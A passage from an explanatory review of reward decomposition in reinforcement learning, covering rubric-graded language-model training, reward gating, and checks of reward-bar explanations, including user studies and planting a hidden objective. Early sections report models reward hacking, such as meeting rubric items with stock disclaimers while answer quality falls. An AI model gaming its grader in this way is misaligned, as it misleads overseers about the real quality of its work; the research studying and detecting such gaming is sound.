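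The training grader made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. It accepted answers that met only part of an item with several requirements, gave credit for claims the answer only implied, or accepted something on the same topic that wasn't what the item required. Its own item scores couldn't reveal these mistakes, because the model had learned to exploit them, but a second set of item scores from better graders did. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a similar measure during training, the share of items that the training grader accepts and a stronger model from another family rejects.

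After a model was trained with the stronger grader on medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions, but judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. When attributes were scored separately on a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. This is good evidence for named attributes, since the rubric total had shown only improvement.

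But the researchers had to add those scores themselves. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on items that reward an answer for containing something. The share of these items that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the items about errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A developer reading the item scores would have seen a large gain and a small loss. A model can also meet a named item without serving the item's purpose. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can satisfy an item about advising the user to see a healthcare provider by adding a stock disclaimer, without really reasoning about safety.

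Mahmoud and colleagues mainly blame rubrics that omit important failures, though they ran each training setup only once and call their evidence for this correlational. *RubricArmor* (2026) adopts this diagnosis and tries to repair defective rubrics before training.

### Merging and reweighting the items

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the item scores. Suppose a medical rubric has four equally weighted items, one for an emergency referral and three for minor advice. An answer with all the minor advice and no referral scores 0.75. If the four items are grouped so that they earn credit only when all are met, the same answer scores 0.

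The researchers first edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions to see how each change affected the reward. Mentioning an extra checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

They then trained models with different versions of the reward. In the table, "coverage" is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and "appropriateness" is the score on physician-written criteria that the researchers kept out of training. A language model assigned both scores.

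| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same sum, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same sum, answers limited to half the length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

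New weights and shorter answers made almost no difference. In medicine, grouping the items without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is fairly strong evidence that the sum was part of the problem there. The sum can't have been the whole problem, since every trained model remained well below the untrained one. In science, the same grouping recovered little, and in writing, appropriateness rose even with a plain sum.

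Of these versions, the one that scored each item separately was the easiest to read as a list of reasons, but also among the easiest to exploit. A group score doesn't show which item failed, and a single score for the whole list shows even less. A developer who trains on either of these can still score the items separately for inspection, but those scores will not add up to the reward the model was trained on.

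### Paying for behaviour only when the answer is right

Another remedy is gating, which gives credit for some parts of the reward only if another part is satisfied. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer questions with a search tool. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms: correctness, "grounding" in the search results, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. Correctness was an F1 score, which measures overlap with the right answer from 0 to 1.

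Every term counted toward the reward whether or not the answer was right, and the model learned to score well on the easier terms. By step 1,000, the reward had reached about 0.50 and grounding about 88%, but the share of exactly correct answers on separate test questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the maximum answer length in case the limit was cutting answers off, but training collapsed again.

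The new reward multiplied the four behaviour terms by a gate:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − penalties), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at F1 = 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the exploitation stopped. However, a later run without the gate got worse but did not collapse, which weakens the evidence for the gate and means the sum may not fully explain the earlier collapse. Two evaluations of the best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, also gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a difference Verma acknowledges but does not resolve.

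*QuarkMedSearch* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison of two formatting rewards for a medical search model. When correct formatting always earned points, separate curves for the two scores showed format rising steadily while correctness fluctuated without improving. When formatting earned points only for correct answers, both scores rose.

Verma's gate also multiplies the penalties, so a completely wrong answer receives no penalty for a dozen repeated searches. *LexiHorizon* (2026) avoids this by gating only its bonus for search effort, not its penalties for malformed or repetitive output.

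A gate also makes each bar depend on more than its name suggests, like the landing drone's points for colour on flat surfaces. If grounding is worth 0.4 before gating, it adds 0.12 to the reward at F1 = 0.5 and 0.29 at F1 = 1. A reader comparing the two bars would think the second answer was better grounded, when it was only more correct. The chart should therefore show the grounding score before gating, with the gate's value next to it.

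## Testing a split before relying on it

Most of the faults described so far do not show in the chart. A designer can look for them with five checks, listed in order of increasing effort. The first needs only a log of rewards, and the last needs a specially trained agent and a group of volunteers.

### Adding up the logged rewards

The first check is whether the category rewards add up to the training reward. The designer logs the total reward and each category's reward at every step, then looks for steps where the categories don't sum to the total. The designer should log the total as the learning algorithm receives it, after any clipping or rescaling, and leave out any remainder category, which would make every sum correct by definition.

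This test catches missing terms, wrong weights and penalties counted more than once. It is especially useful when a language model has rewritten the reward code, as in *TalkToAgent*.

The log has to include the event that the split handles wrongly. If the delivery robot damages a parcel once every 2,000 steps on average, the designer needs about 6,000 steps for a 95% chance of logging any damage. In a simulator, staging each kind of event is quicker.

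The learning algorithm may also add its own reward. Soft actor-critic gives the agent a bonus for varying its choices, so that it doesn't settle too early on one way of acting. MacGlashan and colleagues treat this bonus as an additional category. Without this category, the category rewards would still add up to the environment's reward, but the category values wouldn't add up to the total that the agent learns to maximise.

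Passing this check is almost no evidence that the categories are useful. Grimm and Singh call some splits valid but "uninteresting" because their parts add up correctly but give no information beyond the total.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

The designer can next check whether the agent receives the rewards its category values predict. The designer puts the agent in state s, makes it take action a and then lets it follow its usual policy. The discounted reward in each category, averaged over many runs, should be close to Q_c(s, a). To check an RDX, the designer has to do the same for the action the agent rejected, which usually requires a simulator.

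Rare events make this test slow. Suppose the delivery robot loses 50 points for a collision, and the chance of one is 2% on route A and 12% on route B. Ignoring discounting, the correct collision values are −1 and −6. With 100 runs on each route, the measured difference has a standard error of about 1.8, so a measurement anywhere from 1.5 to 8.5 would be consistent with the predicted advantage of 5. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take about 1,250 runs on each route.

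MacGlashan and colleagues found a fault this way in Lunar Lander. Their agent landed successfully, and most of its category values matched the rewards it received. But its prediction for the landing bonus went flat near the end of the episode, when it should have kept changing as the bonus got closer. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the bonus, and the agent's observations stay constant during the wait, so the agent could not tell how soon the bonus would arrive.

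The researchers added an input that measures how long the lander has been still. They then used 2,000 recorded runs to train two models, one with the new input and one without, to predict the landing reward of the same policy. The table shows how the models did on the last 25 steps of 200 new runs that ended in a landing.

| Inputs | Typical error (root mean square) | Correlation with the observed return |
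|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.61 | 0.521 |
| With time since the lander stopped | 1.05 | 0.996 |

This is good evidence that category values can help locate a fault that doesn't show in the agent's score. The fault probably did little harm, since few decisions remain once the lander has come to rest.

Comparing each category separately is important because errors can cancel in the total. The simulated walking robot on which SAC-D did badly rarely fell during training, so the agent had few examples of how a fall affects its rewards. A fall ends both the reward for moving forward and the penalty for using the motors. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that ordinary soft actor-critic may have done better because these two changes partly offset each other in its single value.

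This check would expose most of the errors that come from the learning rule, such as HRA's phantom gold. But some mismatches don't affect the agent's choices. *Understanding RL Vision*, an analysis of a CoinRun-playing agent, describes moments when the agent's network detected features that weren't in the image. These "hallucinations" explained some errors in its value estimates but were too brief to change its behaviour.

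A pass applies only to the situations the designer tested. An agent that runs to the end of the level rather than to the coin would pass on every level where the coin is at the end. Correct values also pass under any split, even if its labels are misleading.

### Recomputing explanations under other splits

The designer can test how much the explanations depend on the split by keeping the policy fixed and recomputing them under two other reasonable splits. The designer then counts how often the main reason, meaning the largest advantage in MSX⁺, changes.

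Suppose the delivery robot's categories are parcels, battery and collisions, with damage to parcels counted under collisions. Two alternatives are to count that damage under parcels, or to keep it under collisions but separate collisions with people from collisions with objects. The following numbers are invented.

| Main reason | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Same under all three splits | 130 |
| Changes only when damage counts under parcels | 48 |
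| Changes only when collisions are separated | 10 |
| Changes under both alternatives | 12 |
| Total | 200 |

The main reason changes in 70 of the 200 decisions, or 35%. Moving the damage alone is enough to change it in 60 of those 70, so the designer should probably give damage its own category. If the 200 decisions are independent, the main reason likely changes in between 28% and 42% of all the robot's decisions. Decisions from the same trip tend to resemble each other, so the designer should sample from many trips.

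The designer should also write down a rule for what counts as a change before looking at the results. A manager would probably treat "collisions with people" and "collisions" as the same reason, even though the labels differ, but would look for different problems if the reason changed from "parcels" to "collisions".

If each split has its own trained network, some of the changes will come from training rather than from the split. The designer can measure this by learning the values for the original split a second time and counting how many main reasons change. If 30 of the 200 change, training alone could account for many of the 70 changes found between splits. Learning one fine split and adding up its values in different ways is simpler and removes this source of error.

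There is no established threshold for a good result. At 35%, a user should be wary of repeating the main reason without stating the assignment rule. A low figure is harder to interpret because all three splits could have the same fault. For example, if each split counted a shaping reward under parcels, the explanations might agree almost perfectly, but none would show the shaping reward separately.

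### Removing or reweighting a category

A designer can also use a chart to predict how the robot will respond to a change in reward, then test the prediction. The current route's advantage of 5 on collisions outweighs its disadvantages of 3, so the robot should switch to route B if the collision penalty fell below 60% of its current size. To test this, the designer has to retrain the robot with the smaller penalty and see which route it takes. Multiplying the existing collision values by 0.5 and adding up again would not be a test, because the switch follows from the arithmetic.

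Alternatively, the designer can leave the robot unchanged and remove the source of the category. If the robot avoids route B because of the workers there, it should start using that route once they are gone. If it still takes route A, its collision estimate probably depends on something else.

*Understanding RL Vision* applies a version of this test inside the network. The researchers edited the CoinRun agent's weights by hand to blind it to certain hazards, then checked which hazards made the edited agents fail. The test is demanding because the edited agent should start to fail at those hazards but handle everything else as before.

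Retraining is expensive, so it helps to know which category to change. MacGlashan and colleagues' influence measure is meant for this, in agents that can set each motor to any strength. For category c, it is

I_c = λ × ‖∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q₋c(s, a)‖

Here Q₋c is the total without category c, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the action (the direction in which a value rises fastest, and how steeply it rises), and λ is a step size. Q minus Q₋c is category c's own weighted value, so the category's influence is how steeply that value changes with the action. Dividing each influence by the sum of all the influences gives shares that add up to 1.

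These shares can be misleading near the best action. The total is flat there unless the best setting is at the limit of the motor's range, so with only two categories and one motor, the categories' slopes must be equal and opposite. Each category then has a 50% share, however much reward is at stake in either.

The researchers used influence to diagnose a two-legged robot that had to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward. The robot's predictions for forward progress were close to zero, which suggested that it often stood still and predicted that it would keep doing so. The researchers inferred that the penalty was discouraging the robot from trying to walk.

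To test this, they trained robots with the penalty for falling at almost zero and gradually restored it. Over the first 200,000 training updates, these robots made significantly more forward progress than robots with the full penalty, across ten trials of each. The paper reports that the penalty's weight came close to its full value after a million updates. But the weight would reach 0.96 after about 5,100 updates under the paper's formula and constants, so the formula, the constants or the reported timing is probably wrong.

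The behaviour changed as the influence measure implied, which supports the diagnosis. A stronger test would also have reduced another penalty, such as the one for using the motors, to see whether the effect was specific to the falling penalty. The experiment also concerns how a robot learns, so it only indirectly supports using influence to explain a trained robot's individual choices. The researchers also give an example of such an explanation from a single run, in which the falling penalty became dominant when the robot was about to drop into a pit and again when it got stuck and stood still.

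This check can miss a category when another reward can produce the same behavior, as with the lunar lander's reward for its left leg. Retraining also produces a different agent, whose other behavior may have changed. Training varies from run to run, so the designer should retrain several agents at each weight.

### What people have learned from reward bars

None of these checks involves the people who will read the chart. Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play the researchers' strategy game with reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. At each of 14 turns, they predicted which of four objects the agent would attack before seeing its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct concepts.

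| Comparison of description scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | F(1, 59) = 8.369, p = 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw bars against everyone who didn't | F(1, 122) = 6.454, p = 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who didn't | F(1, 122) = 3.001, p = 0.086 |

Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with neither. The bars seem to have helped participants grasp certain ideas. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars, and so had everyone who noticed its paranoia. The significance tests treat participants as independent, but the researchers assigned explanations to whole sessions rather than individuals, so the p-values may be somewhat too small.

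The prediction results were much less encouraging. No group improved over the 14 turns, and which explanation worked best depended on the turn. Everyone who saw only reward bars got the tenth turn wrong, when the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones. Bars may have helped at the fourth turn, where 77% of participants wrongly expected the agent to protect a friend and 68% of those who got it right had seen bars. However, the paper reports that 19 participants got it right, which doesn't match the 23% of 124 participants, or about 29, that its percentage implies.

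Participants with both explanations also showed signs of overload. At three turns they made the worst predictions of any group, while people with no explanation made the best. At every turn, the extra time they took was more than the sum of the extra times for bars alone and maps alone. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. One wrote that it was "confusing all around to figure out the main factor". At four other turns, at least 75% of the people with no explanation predicted correctly, so an explanation could add little.

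Septon and colleagues instead tested whether people can tell which rewards an agent prefers. After screening, they had 127 participants in a highway experiment and 159 in a Pacman experiment. Some participants saw still images with reward bars, and the rest saw short videos without them. Both the images and the videos showed either typical moments or "important" ones, where the choice of action made a large difference to the expected reward. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent preferred, or that it was indifferent.

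Bars improved the answers in both experiments, whichever moments people saw:

| Comparison | Highway | Pacman |
|---|---|---|
| Bars, typical moments, against video, typical moments | U = 736, p = 0.014 | U = 1187, p < 0.001 |
| Bars, typical moments, against video, important moments | U = 791, p = 0.017 | U = 1176, p < 0.001 |
| Bars, important moments, against video, typical moments | U = 532, p = 0.014 | U = 1286, p < 0.001 |
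| Bars, important moments, against video, important moments | U = 571, p = 0.018 | U = 1332, p < 0.001 |

Choosing important moments significantly helped people who saw videos of Pacman (U = 935, p = 0.002), but not people who saw videos of the highway. It made no significant overall difference to people who saw reward bars. U compares the rankings of two groups, and its size depends on how many people are in each, so the p-values are easier to compare.

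People found it hard to tell which of an agent's preferences was stronger when the preferences were close. The table shows the share of correct answers for two such agents. For the Pacman agent, the question was whether it valued blue ghosts more than normal pills.

| What people saw | "Fast and Furious" highway agent | Blue-ghost Pacman agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bars, important moments | 55% | 31% |
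| Bars, typical moments | 44% | 20% |
| Video, important moments | 26% | 30% |
| Video, typical moments | 18% | 12% |

For the Pacman agent, bars added almost nothing when people saw important moments. The subgroups were small and the margins of error were wide, so these results can't support firm conclusions about which combination is best.

A more basic problem with the Pacman experiment is that its answer key came partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars also display, divided by category. Someone who reads the bars correctly will therefore tend to agree with the answer key even if the values incorrectly predict what the agent will do. So although the experiment is good evidence that people can read the bars, it is much weaker evidence that the bars accurately predict the agent's behavior.

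In the highway game, the answer key was the list of training rewards, which doesn't depend on the bars. But training rewards can predict behaviour poorly, and no bar showed the crash penalty. A better answer key for both games would be the reward each agent went on to collect in each category.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), two of whom worked on the earlier highway study, tested a new kind of explanation in the same setting. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* used videos of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action and then followed its policy for seven more steps. In the first study, each of 115 participants saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three kinds.

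| Explanation | First study, correct | Second study, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Summary video only | 31% | – |
| Videos of the alternative action | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than bars alone in both studies (p < 0.001). Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice could have contributed to that result, but it can't explain the result of the first study. This is a good reason to show what an action leads to alongside the bars. Participants didn't enjoy the combination, though, and 53% of those in the second study ranked it last of the three.

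The combination helped most with an agent whose two main preferences, changing lanes and driving in the right-most lane, tend to go together. The paper's table gives this agent 8 points for the right-most lane and 3 for changing lanes, but the text ranks changing lanes higher. If the answer key had the same mistake, the results for this agent would be hard to interpret.

Better understanding may also not lead to better decisions. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested altered game images that show what would have made an agent act differently. The images raised participants' scores for understanding the agents to 50% of the maximum, compared with 60% for reward bars in an earlier study. But the images didn't help participants choose the right agent for a particular task, which is closer to relying on an explanation.

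Nobody seems to have published a study that varies the split. Two literature searches found none, and these studies of reward bars each gave all participants the same categories for a given game. Septon and colleagues suggest that the method's usefulness may depend on how well the reward divides into parts that users find meaningful, but they didn't test this.

Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Half the participants would see an explanation of the delivery robot's choice that counts damaged parcels under collisions, and the other half would see one that counts them under parcels. Both groups would then say which route delivers more parcels and which has more collisions. Since the robot and the routes are the same, any difference between the groups' answers would come from the split.

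### Hiding an objective on purpose

The last check is whether people notice an objective that has no category of its own. The designer deliberately trains an agent with such an objective, explains its choices in the usual way and asks people what the agent is trying to do. For example, the delivery robot could earn 2 points whenever it passes a certain window, with those points counted under "battery". The category rewards would still add up to the total, and accurate category values would still match what the robot receives, but the explanations would give saving battery as the reason for its detours past the window.

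The test needs a second robot without the bonus for comparison. If 14 out of 20 people suspect a hidden objective in the first robot and 12 out of 20 suspect one in the second, there is little evidence that the bonus caused the suspicion.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* reports that saliency maps, a different kind of explanation, allowed non-experts to detect when an agent was earning high rewards for the wrong reasons. This precedent is encouraging, but a saliency map might highlight the window, whereas a reward chart can only show a surprisingly large battery bar.

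The closest recent precedent is the Ms. Pacman study by Towers and colleagues, but its participants chose from a list of goals, which would make a hidden objective much too easy to find. The designer should ask an open question first and offer a list only afterwards, if at all. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* also warns that an explanation that fully describes the goal defeats the purpose of the test.

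Asking people whether they feel they understand the agent can't replace testing whether they do. In Towers and colleagues' study, participants who read a description of the agent's next action were right about its goal only 20.8% of the time when they were "very confident", which is worse than guessing. The researchers regretted asking only four questions about each kind of explanation and not checking that participants were still paying attention.

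The designer can make the test harder by giving the agent a proxy goal that earns no reward, as in CoinRun. The chart has no bar for such a goal, so people could notice it only by comparing the chart with what the agent does. If they miss it, the chart is no evidence that an agent lacks such a goal. Even if they notice it, a goal that nobody thought of in advance may be harder to spot.
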